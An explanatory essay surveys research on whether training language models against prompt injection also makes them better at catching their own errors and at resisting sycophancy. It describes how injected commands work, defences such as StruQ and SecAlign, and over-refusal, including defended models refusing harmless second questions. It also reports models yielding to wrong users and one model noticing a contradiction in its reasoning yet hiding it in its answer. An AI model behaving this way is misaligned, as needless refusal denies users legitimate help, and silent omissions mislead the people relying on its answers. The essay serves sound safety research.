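# Does training a language model to distrust its inputs make it doubt itself?

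## What would it mean for distrust of inputs to become distrust of oneself?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next words in a text. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Much of what a chatbot reads comes from people its developer has no reason to trust. A web page may contain a hidden command, or a user may insist on something false, and developers train their models to resist both. The models also make their own mistakes, and often continue as if those mistakes were true. It would be useful if training a model to be suspicious of web pages also made it better at catching its own errors and less likely to give way to users who are wrong. Most of the evidence on whether this happens is indirect.

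Distrust in a model has to be defined by observable behavior. A model distrusts a passage when it becomes less likely to obey, repeat or build on that passage.

### One stream of text

Suspicion of inputs might spread to a model's own words because the model has no separate channel for them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything a model sees as one continuous stream of tokens (words or pieces of words). The stream includes the developer's instructions, the user's questions, retrieved documents and the model's own earlier replies. Tags divide it into chat roles, labels that show who wrote each stretch of text: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model itself, and "tool" for web pages, search results and the output of other programs. The model produces one token at a time, and the software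 adds each one to the stream before the model processes it again to produce the next, so the model's output is part of its input from the second token of a reply onward.

According to Ye and colleagues, each label comes with a default attitude. By default, the model treats user text as external, possibly hostile, and needing a response. It treats tool text as material to use but never to obey, and assistant text as its own, to trust and continue. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning also has a label and is trusted by default. Training that made a model doubt itself would have to work against this trust.

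Models pick up such defaults after their initial training on large amounts of text, in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations with good replies, mostly written by someone other than the model, and adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more probable.

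Developers use both methods to teach models an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which puts system instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, then anything in tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every instruction ranked above it. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

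The ranking covers instructions but not claims, so a model could follow it perfectly, ignore every command in a web page, and still believe the page's false statistics. It also leaves out the model's own earlier text.

### A command, a claim and one's own words

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and the page contains a hidden command to upload a file of passwords to a stranger's server. This is prompt injection, in which somebody plants a command in text the model has to process, hoping the model will obey it. The model doesn't need to judge what is true to respond correctly, because the command came from a web page and web pages have no authority to give commands.

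Knowing that a claim came from a user is little help in deciding whether to accept it. Suppose a model answers a legal question correctly, and the user says the answer is wrong, mentions being a government regulator, and asks for a different one. If the model gives way, it is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with or yielding to a user when the evidence does not support doing so. But users are often right, and a model that never gave way would be impossible to correct.

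The remaining case is the model's own earlier words. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a very simple example, in which the model is asked what 1 + 1 makes. When the user's message says the answer is 3, the model points out that it is 2. When "The answer is 3" appears in the model's own reply, the model ends its turn without correcting it. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot, where self-correction means finding and fixing an error in one's own output without being told it is there.

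But Tsui inserted that 3; no model wrote it. Text that someone else writes and places at the start of a model's reply or reasoning is called prefill. An error in prefill is off-policy, meaning a person or another model produced it, while an on-policy error is one the model made itself.

Experimenters have a good reason to prefer planted errors. If a model corrects an error in the user's message but not the same error in its own reply, it evidently has the knowledge, so ignorance can't explain the failure. With an on-policy error, it might, since a model that wrote a wrong date unaided may have learned the wrong date. When Tsui took errors that models had made unaided and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and the rest could reflect ignorance, reluctance, or both. But the model might never have made the planted errors itself, and they may stand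 out in a way that its real mistakes do not. A training method that helps only with planted errors may have taught the model to spot text it didn't write.

### What training on injected commands could teach

If a developer trains a model on thousands of injected commands until it ignores nearly all of them, the model could have learned any of several quite different lessons.

The hopeful possibility is that training rewards the model for checking whether a piece of text should influence it, and the model comes to do this everywhere. It should then become less sycophantic, resisting false corrections while still accepting true ones. It should also get better at correcting errors, both planted ones and its own, even though the training included no examples of either.

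A narrower possibility is that the model learns only not to obey text under the tool label. This rule should not affect self-correction. It should not reduce sycophancy either, and might slightly increase it, because the correct behaviour in the training examples is usually to stick with what the user asked for. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that perceives a command as tool output from one that merely recognises a familiar attack, and they argue that only the first would be protected against new attacks. Perfect role perception would be a major success for security, but it would leave the model's default trust in assistant text unchanged.

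There is little doubt that models treat the same words differently depending on their source. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took wrong claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, from a model's reasoning and repeated them word for word under a user, tool or memory label. Most of the models they tested were more likely to identify the error under the new label. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models claims attributed to users and to documents, using two sets of questions. The document's claim had more influence than the user's in 39 of the 54 pairings of model and question set, whereas the instruction hierarchy ranks users' commands above those in documents. What models learn about which sources to believe therefore seems to differ from what they learn about which sources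 to obey.

The least welcome possibility is that the model learns surface cues: features such as position, wording or topic that went with bad input in training but do not make input bad. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put this formally. Let $x$ be a prompt, $z$ its label in the training data (benign or attack), and $\phi(x)$ some surface feature. Their condition is that the feature carries far more information about the label than the intent behind the prompt does:

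$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z)$$

If a feature is more informative than intent about the training label, the model can do well in training by rejecting whatever shows that feature. No feature can be more informative than intent where intent determines the label, but one can be nearly as informative and much easier for a model to pick up. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model learning the shortcut "if you see a password, refuse", which leads to over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests or content.

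If a model has learned only to spot surface cues of an attack, its self-correction should not improve, because its own fluent mistakes don't look like attacks. But a user's objection does share features with an attack, since it comes late in the conversation and tells the model to drop what it was doing. The model might therefore reject more objections, whether true or false, and score as less sycophantic. A model may also have learned some of each lesson, in proportions that depend on the training data.

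### Wariness and judgement

A model can reject more input without getting better at judging it, and a single percentage doesn't show whether its judgment has improved. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions under uncertainty, measures the two separately. It assumes that a judge accepts a correction when the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. True corrections produce more evidence on average than false ones, but the amounts for each follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. Discrimination is how well the judge tells good input from bad. Its measure, d-prime, is the distance between the curves' peaks in units of their shared standard deviation. The criterion is how much evidence the judge needs before accepting any input, good or bad, measured as the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

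Let $H$ be the share of true corrections that a model accepts and $F$ the share of false ones. In the notation of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, with $F$ for their false-alarm rate,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A negative criterion means that the model accepts readily, a positive one that it is hard to persuade.

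Suppose a model receives 100 true and 100 false corrections and accepts 90 of the true and 60 of the false. Its d-prime is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and its criterion is −½(1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77. Two imaginary training methods, A and B, change the model as follows.

| | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | d-prime | Criterion | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 60 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 130 |
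| After training A | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 140 |
| After training B | 90 | 20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 170 |

Training B has taught the model to judge. Training A has made it warier but hardly better at telling true from false, and it now rejects 30 more good corrections. A test that counts only how often the model gives way to a user who is wrong would not distinguish them, since both score 20. Overall accuracy also makes A look better than it is, because A gains ten decisions only because the old threshold was too lenient for an even mix of true and false. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of people who check AI-assisted work, where crediting only the errors they catch rewards reflexive suspicion.

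The starting row is invented but plausible. In experiments by Li, Chu and colleagues, models that had the wrong answer adopted a correct outside claim in 78% to 90% of cases on average, while models that had the right answer kept it when given a wrong claim in only 31% to 41%.

Nor is wariness bad in itself. The best threshold depends on how common false corrections are and on what each kind of mistake costs. As a ratio of likelihoods, it is

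$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{false})}{\Pr(\text{true})} \times \frac{\text{stakes when the correction is false}}{\text{stakes when it is true}}, \qquad c = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}.$$

If nine in ten corrections are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, a model with a d-prime of 1.03 does best with a criterion of about −2.1. It then accepts nearly all the true corrections and about 95% of the false ones. That looks like gross sycophancy, but it would be a sensible policy for a model that is so poor at telling true corrections from false ones and has such reliable users.

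The criterion moves easily in language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on classifying texts as AI-written or not, with prompts that gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. In the 14 comparisons where answers did not cluster at one extreme, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d-prime in 3. Dong and colleagues, who studied whether models can tell when an action is warranted, shifted the criterion by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. They then trained four models to imitate their own altered copies, which made the shift permanent without significantly changing discrimination. Training on correct labels raised discrimination and also moved the criterion.

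This suggests what to expect from training against injected text. A model trained on many attacks learns, in effect, that bad input is common, and the easiest way to adapt is to shift its criterion. Any claim that the training also improved discrimination therefore needs evidence.

### Doubting the user protects the answer

When a user corrects a model's answer, the model has to doubt either the user or itself. If it doubts the user, it keeps its answer, which is good only if the answer was right. After training A, the imaginary model rejects 40 true corrections, up from 10, and each rejection leaves one of its own mistakes uncorrected. The same change in behaviour has made it less sycophantic and worse at getting its errors fixed.

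Instructing a model to resist wrong corrections can also make it reject right ones. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) challenged seven models on questions that each model had consistently answered right or consistently answered wrong. Two versions of GPT-6 distinguished right challenges from wrong ones fairly well, with d-prime between 1.5 and 1.8. Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96% to 100% of the time whether or not the user was right, which is too close to the ceiling for a usable d-prime. When users claimed authority, an instruction to change an answer only on evidence that survives re-examination reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted correct challenges from 99% to 38%. The same instruction raised GPT-6 Luna's criterion for changing an answer but did not improve its discrimination. Because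 a model's right and wrong answers necessarily come from different questions, d-prime in this design partly reflects which questions the model finds hard.

Models use something like self-knowledge when deciding whether to give way. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that they give way more often when their original answer was wrong, although they still abandon a fair number of correct ones.

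A model's own earlier answer can influence it even when the user offers no opinion. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it reconsider, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. The prompt showed Gemma its first answer half the time and hid it otherwise. Gemma switched in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never switched. Yet Gemma also gave opposing advice more weight than a Bayesian calculation would allow. Training that only reduced the weight it gave opposing advice would leave its attachment to its own visible answer in place, with less to counteract it.

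## What does research on vigilance in people and in models lead us to expect?

People have a similar problem. Most of what they know comes from others, some of whom are mistaken or lying, and they also make mistakes of their own. Psychologists have studied how people handle both, and people seem to be better at catching others' mistakes and lies than at catching their own mistakes.

### Why people check what others tell them

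Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for checking what others tell them before believing it. Listeners benefit from hearing what is true and relevant, but speakers benefit when listeners think or do what the speakers want, and sometimes a falsehood achieves that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Since people talk all the time, Sperber and colleagues conclude that listeners must have some way of adjusting their trust.

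On this account, honest mistakes are a smaller problem than deception. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so relying blindly on their competence might still be a good policy. Vigilance may be indispensable because people can deceive us. We therefore direct it at what others tell us rather than at our own beliefs, which may be false but don't come from a speaker with different interests.

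Vigilance in this sense differs from distrust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other enough to walk close together but keep half an eye on everyone's path and pay more attention when somebody is behaving oddly. In signal detection terms, a vigilant listener has good discrimination, meaning they can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones, while a distrustful listener has a strict criterion, meaning they need more convincing to accept any claim.

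Some of the checks concern whether the source is competent and well-meaning. A good informant has to be both, but a person can be one without the other, or both on one subject and neither on another. For example, an expert on Japanese prints is less reliable when selling one. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

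Other checks concern the content. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so noticing a conflict between them and the new claim tends to take little extra effort. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Becoming a doctor takes many years, so you have to give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your confidence in Lucy. An instruction hierarchy checks only the source, but judging a user's correction requires checking the content as well.

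The case of Gil also shows how vigilance toward others can lead to self-scrutiny, because Lucy's remark makes you re-examine something you already believed. But you re-examine it only when somebody says something that conflicts with it. If nobody mentions Gil's age, you may never correct your mistake about his job.

Sperber and colleagues extend the idea to reasoning. Two of them, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, developed a theory that people reason mainly to convince others and to judge others' arguments. This would explain why people mostly look for reasons that support what they already think. In a group whose members disagree, this habit does little harm and saves work, because each person makes their own case and checks everybody else's. Without anyone to disagree with them, people can become overconfident. Sperber and colleagues also speculate that people reasoning alone are having an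 imaginary conversation, and they predict that encouraging people to imagine one would help them reason. If they are right, people can be vigilant towards their own thoughts, but they do it by treating those thoughts as somebody else's.

### Are listeners any good at it?

Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), accepts that people look out for deception but doubts that this helps them much. In experiments where half the statements are lies, people judge about 54% correctly, compared with 50% by chance. That corresponds to a d-prime of only about 0.2.

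People also rely on at least one unreliable surface cue. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. Of the 46 studies in a review that Michaelian cites, five found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship.

If listeners are this poor at spotting lies, something else must keep communication reliable, and Michaelian suggests it is speakers' honesty. Most people tell the truth most of the time, because lying takes mental effort, feels bad and can ruin a reputation. Listeners in experiments tend to believe what they hear, which Michaelian considers a sensible policy when lies are rare. Similarly, a lenient criterion suits a model with reliable users.

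Sperber, in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), replied that speakers' honesty is to a large extent an effect of listeners' vigilance. If so, the rarity of lies doesn't show that vigilance does little. The two disagree partly about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian also thinks that the prospect of discovery deters liars, but classes later discovery, through physical evidence or another witness, as ordinary sensitivity to evidence rather than vigilance. Michaelian's argument also concerns only honesty, and leaves open whether people are better at judging competence.

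Michaelian's mechanism does little to protect a model reading the web, because an attacker who hides a command in a page has no reputation to lose with the model and can try again. Neither side's account gives people a reason to apply the same checks to themselves.

Michaelian also draws on the communication researcher Timothy Levine, who concluded that neither training nor experience, such as years of police work, significantly improves people's accuracy at catching liars. Training should help if people do badly mainly because they watch for the wrong signs. Levine thinks most liars give nothing away, while a few are so transparent that almost anybody catches them, which would leave very little for training to teach.

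This suggests that training in suspicion can improve discrimination only if the input contains some usable difference between good and bad. Where it doesn't, extra suspicion can only shift the criterion. Models have an advantage over people trying to detect lies, because they can often check a claim against what they know or work the problem out again. It is unclear whether training against injected text gets them to do so.

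### People are harder on their own arguments when they think a stranger wrote them

It is hard to compare how people treat their own reasoning with how they treat other people's, because the arguments differ in quality. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, solved this problem by tricking people into judging their own arguments. They recruited 237 people online in the United States and gave them five syllogisms, short logic problems with one premise left unstated. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote their reason.

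Participants then saw all five problems again and could change their answers. Each problem came with a reminder of the answer they had given, plus a different answer and an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. For four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the argument. For the remaining problem, the researchers swapped the answers. They told participants they had given an answer that they had not, and presented their real answer and argument as the other participant's. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness.

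Among the participants who did not notice, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected their arguments for invalid answers more often (66%) than their arguments for valid ones (41%). A second experiment, with 174 people, gave very similar rejection rates: 58% overall, 69% for invalid answers and 43% for valid ones.

The second experiment also measured how critical people were while they still knew the reasoning was theirs. Participants gave a fast, intuitive answer, then had to write an argument for it and could change the answer if the argument didn't hold up. Most kept their answer, and they were no more likely to abandon an invalid answer than a valid one. For participants who missed the later swap, the counts on the swapped problem convert into d-prime and criterion as follows.

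| | Accepted when valid | Accepted when invalid | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying their own quick answer | 76% | 80% | −0.14 | −0.77 |
| Judging their own argument as a stranger's | 57% | 31% | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Participants became stricter, as one would expect, but they also went from not distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones to doing so moderately well. So they had some ability to judge arguments of this kind but had not been applying it to their own. The d-primes are rough because they come from 86 people and because the valid and invalid answers came from different people.

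Another reason for caution is that Trouche and colleagues had to exclude everyone who later said they had noticed the swap, which was 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second. Many of them may have been fooled, because only 32% and 40% of them could say which problem the swap was in. But participants who had answered the problem correctly were more likely to report noticing, by 64% to 41% in the first experiment and 61% to 30% in the second. The results therefore over-represent people who were worse at the problem, and perhaps people who understood their own argument less well and so were easier to fool.

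The other reason is that the swap changed the name on the argument and also made participants think they had previously held a different view. Trouche and colleagues consider this important because people generally examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion and skim it when they agree, whoever wrote it. Participants in the final stage also always saw both the valid answer and an invalid one, and comparing them may have made the valid one easier to pick. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from thinking that somebody else had written the argument. Models may differ from people here, since changing the label alone affected most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

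### Knowing about a bias is not enough

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), found that even people who know about common biases see them mostly in others. They gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions were neutral, calling each bias an "effect" or "tendency". On average, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average American's at 6.75.

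Stanford students might have good reason to think they are less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, but the students still rated their own bias at 5.05 and the average classmate's at 5.85. In a third survey, 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport also considered themselves less biased than those around them. According to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), researchers have since found the effect in children too.

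These ratings measure what people believe about themselves, and any one student might really have been less biased than the rest. But Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise bias in specific judgements they had made. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read an explanation of how this tendency could have affected their ratings, and insisted that the ratings were accurate. In another, participants took a test and then judged how valid it was. They recognised that a peer's judgement of the test was self-serving, but thought that their own similarly self-serving judgement was unbiased.

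The effect did not extend to every weakness. When the researchers asked the second group of students about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, the students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates, although the difference was not statistically significant. People almost always notice when they miss a deadline, but a biased judgement feels accurate to the person making it. A model's mistakes might also differ in how easy they are for it to notice. When a program it has written crashes, the model gets an error message, but it gets no such signal when it writes a wrong date in a fluent paragraph.

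### Skilled models can still take bad advice

The human research concerns two kinds of checking, outward and inward. Two studies suggest that more capable models are not necessarily better even at outward checking, so both kinds may not improve on their own as models become more capable.

Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested five models on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make a puzzle impossible to finish. In the February 2026 version of the study, each model played ten puzzles alone and then played them with advice from each of the five models, including itself. The advisors had the correct solution from a planning program. Some were told to help the player, and others to mislead it by recommending wasted moves or moves that would make the puzzle impossible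 to finish.

Good advice helped almost every player. On average, players solved 88% of puzzles with good advice and 37% with bad advice. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast solved 100% and 98% of puzzles when playing alone, but with bad advice GPT-5 solved 88% and Grok 4 Fast solved only 24%. Grok 4 Fast could have won nearly every game by ignoring the advice. Skill at the puzzles did not predict vigilance across the five models, though a sample that small could only have shown a strong relationship.

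Robinson and colleagues measure vigilance with a score from −1 to 1. A player gains a point for succeeding despite bad advice or because of good advice, and loses one for failing because of bad advice or despite good advice. The score leaves out games in which the player would have done what the advisor wanted anyway. A model that sometimes needs help therefore can't do well by always obeying or always ignoring its advisor. But GPT-5 never needed help, so its score of 0.76, the highest of the five models, comes entirely from games with bad advice. A copy that ignored all advice would have scored 1. The result shows that GPT-5 is hard to mislead, but not that it can tell good advice from bad.

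Warning the players that the advisor might be trying to mislead them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.03 to 0.63, but DeepSeek R1's only from 0.16 to 0.18. In the February experiments, players received this warning only when the advice was bad, so Gemini may have become better at judging advice or just less likely to follow any.

Resisting bad advice seems to take models extra reasoning. Players that solved a puzzle despite a misleading advisor wrote more reasoning than when they solved it alone. Players that could solve a puzzle alone but failed it with a misleading advisor generally wrote less, possibly because they found the advisor's plan plausible and followed it instead of working out their own.

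### Noticing a problem and mentioning it

In the second study, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on errors in the question itself. They added flaws to mathematics problems. In one example, a library has 50 books, half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. Other problems contained a false inference or came with a partly finished solution that had a mistake in it. The researchers gave each of the 1,200 flawed problems to 15 models, both with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors.

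The models pointed out between 4.0% and 40.5% of the flaws without the instruction, and between 53.5% and 77.9% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini changed the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The gap still shows that a model can be able to find most flaws but rarely point them out unprompted.

Models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better. DeepSeek-V3, which does not, had the highest unprompted score, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored only 19.6%. But reasoning helped when the researchers compared the same model with and without it. The largest of the three Qwen3 models rose from 24.7% to 35.3% with its reasoning mode on, and the two smaller ones also improved. This suggests that reasoning can help a model detect flawed premises, but that other differences between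 models matter more.

Sometimes a model found the flaw but didn't report it. In one problem, a girl uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, but the problem also gives the amount she uses as 182 yards, which is half. R1's reasoning identified the contradiction and returned to it several times, but its final answer used the 182 yards and gave a total without mentioning the conflict. Li and colleagues count only what appears in the final answer, so a low score can mean that a model missed the flaw or that it found the flaw and didn't report it. They suggest that training rewards models for completing the task and not for criticising it. Missing a flaw and failing to report one are equally bad for the user, but would need different remedies.

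An instruction to look for errors might also make models find errors that aren't there. The scoring partly guards against this, because a model gets credit only for identifying the actual flaw. But Li and colleagues did not test the same instruction on sound problems, so we don't know how many good premises the models would have rejected.

The models' unprompted scores were lowest on problems that gave them a partly finished solution and had them continue from a step that was already wrong. They mostly carried on from the mistake, even though it was in the user's message, which models are supposed to be wary of by default. Being asked to continue a piece of work may discourage checking, whoever wrote it, and a model is always continuing its own work when it writes a reply.

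### What people can tell us about models

None of the human results is evidence about models. Sperber and colleagues explain outward vigilance by the conflicting interests of speakers and listeners over the course of human evolution, and models have no such history. Their habits come from training, and the training data could include a model's own mistakes as well as injected commands. Models may have picked up human habits of argument from the human writing they are trained on, but they may equally have picked up the habits of proofreaders and referees. Models also lack a person's memory of having thought of an argument, and have only the text and a label showing where it came from.

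Research on people shows that a reasoner can judge other people's arguments well and its own poorly, even when the arguments are identical. So if a reasoner judges others' arguments well, we can't infer that it judges its own well. The research also suggests where to look for exceptions. People scrutinise their own reasoning better when they think it is somebody else's, when they disagree with its conclusion, or when its consequences become too obvious to miss.

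We predict that training a model on hostile inputs could greatly improve its vigilance toward outside text while leaving its scrutiny of its own text roughly unchanged. The model might still find faults in its own text when that text is labeled as coming from another source, when it is instructed to look for them, or when a test fails. Otherwise, it would continue from its mistakes as before. This prediction would be weakened if a model trained only to resist injected commands began, without prompting, to correct errors in its own replies while leaving its correct work alone.

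## What do models learn when they are trained to distrust injected text?

A model can learn from its training examples only what distinguishes the responses they reward from those they don't. The best-known methods against prompt injection usually reward the response the model would have given without the injected command. The model doesn't have to mention the command or explain why it ignored it. Such training can therefore teach a model to resist injected commands without teaching it to examine anything.

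### How to train a model to ignore a command

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old trick on the telephone network. Early networks carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who could whistle at 2600 hertz could make free calls. Engineers fixed this by giving the signals a separate channel, and StruQ tries to do something similar for language models.

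In one defense, software puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers, before the model receives them. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data so an attacker can't fake a section break. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to obey only the instruction section. The researchers started with an ordinary set of instructions, data and good responses, and left half of it unchanged. In the other half, they added an unrelated instruction to the end of the data, wherever an example had data, and kept the original response as the target. For example, if the instruction asks whether an email is trying to sell something, and the email ends with an unrelated question, the target response classifies the email and ignores the question.

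On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, this training worked well against attacks written by hand. The most effective attack succeeded 96% of the time before training, and none succeeded more than 2% of the time afterward. But attacks that a computer search had tuned to each model still succeeded more than half the time.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace part of this weakness to what StruQ optimises. Let $x$ be a prompt with an injected command, $y_w$ the response to the real instruction, and $y_l$ the response to the injected one. StruQ minimises $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, which makes the good response more probable but never shows the model a bad one. SecAlign trains on both, using preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour one response over another. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

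$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the good response gains probability relative to the bad one. With SecAlign, most of the search-tuned attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time.

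StruQ and SecAlign assume that data never contains a legitimate instruction. That assumption doesn't hold for messages from a chatbot's user. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's ranking, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to follow them all. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if that was impossible. They treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting. The model became more resistant even to kinds of attack left out of the training, but it also refused harmless requests more often.

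All three methods date from 2024, and developers have long since replaced the models, but newer training sets still reward much the same behaviour. Consistency training, which aims to reduce sycophancy, similarly trains the model to respond as it would have had the user not given an opinion.

The 2024 hierarchy ranked the model's own text below the user's messages and above tool output. But in the training examples that Wallace and colleagues describe, the model's earlier text never conflicts with anything else. Training that enforced the rank might have taught the model to trust its own earlier text less. OpenAI's later ranking omits the model's own text.

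### Harmless questions that defended models won't answer

In StruQ's altered examples, the extra instruction always comes after the real one. A model could fit them with the intended rule, "obey only the instruction section", or with a cruder one, "do the first thing asked and ignore anything later". Both rules produce the target response to every altered prompt, so the loss on these examples doesn't favour the intended rule. The rules give different responses only on prompts where something that comes later should be answered, and StruQ's recipe doesn't add any.

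In January 2026, Li and colleagues, in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for crude rules of this kind. They gave defended models only harmless prompts and varied one feature at a time: the position of a question, the presence of certain words, or the topic. Because the prompts were all harmless, a rise in refusals suggests that the model has learned to react to the feature.

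To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and scored each answer separately. The results below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| | Refused first question | Refused second question | Second question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4% | 62% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6% | 90% | 5% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34% | 29.5% |
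| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

Llama 3 still had the knowledge it needed. With StruQ, it got 60% of first questions right, compared with 68% before. When a prompt contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ responded to each successive question less often.

These effects are very large, but some of the apparent failures may be what the defences are meant to produce. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to carry out one task and ignore any others in the data. If the second question is in the data section, the model has been trained to leave it unanswered. Skipping it is a clear error only if both questions are in the instruction section. In either case, the model isn't judging intent, since it treats a harmless exam question much as it would treat an attack.

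Li and colleagues' explanation for such shortcuts assumes that each training prompt is labeled as benign or an attack. StruQ and SecAlign instead train on examples of good responses, and SecAlign also uses bad ones. The explanation still applies, because a model can get the responses right by relying on position.

The evidence on trigger words is much weaker for these models. Out of 113 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks, undefended Llama 3 refused 8, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 14 and Llama 3 with SecAlign refused 18, based on the reported percentages. The corresponding numbers for Mistral were 3, 17 and 0. Mistral with StruQ also refused 11% of ordinary harmless prompts, so the trigger words can't explain most of its 17 refusals.

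The largest increases, of 40 to 50 percentage points, came from separate programs that screen prompts before they reach a model. ProtectAIv2 rejected 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9% of those with trigger words. LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% and 58.5%. When the researchers deleted the trigger words, ProtectAIv2's rejection rate fell to 23.8%, but LakeraGuard's fell only to 47.7%, so something else about those prompts was also causing rejections.

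On unfamiliar subjects, average accuracy across three exams fell from 23.3% for undefended Mistral to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the defence training not covering these subjects. But they didn't compare these results with results on familiar subjects, and the averages match those from the two-question prompts, so position could explain most of the drop.

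### Recognising a role by the wrong features

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that ordinary tests always put the attack in the lower-ranked role, so these tests can't show whether a defended model noticed who gave a command or only recognised a familiar attack. The researchers therefore moved the same sentence from one role to another.

One experiment used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on examples in the style of the 2024 instruction hierarchy. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and an extra sentence told it to drop the restriction. When the extra sentence was in the user's message, where it has no authority, the fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time. When it was in the system message, where it has as much authority as the restriction, the model refused 99.2% of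 the time. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second, so its response depended on the source of the sentence much more than the fine-tuned model's did. The 74% isn't a better score than 99.2%, because a system message that contradicts itself has no clearly correct response.

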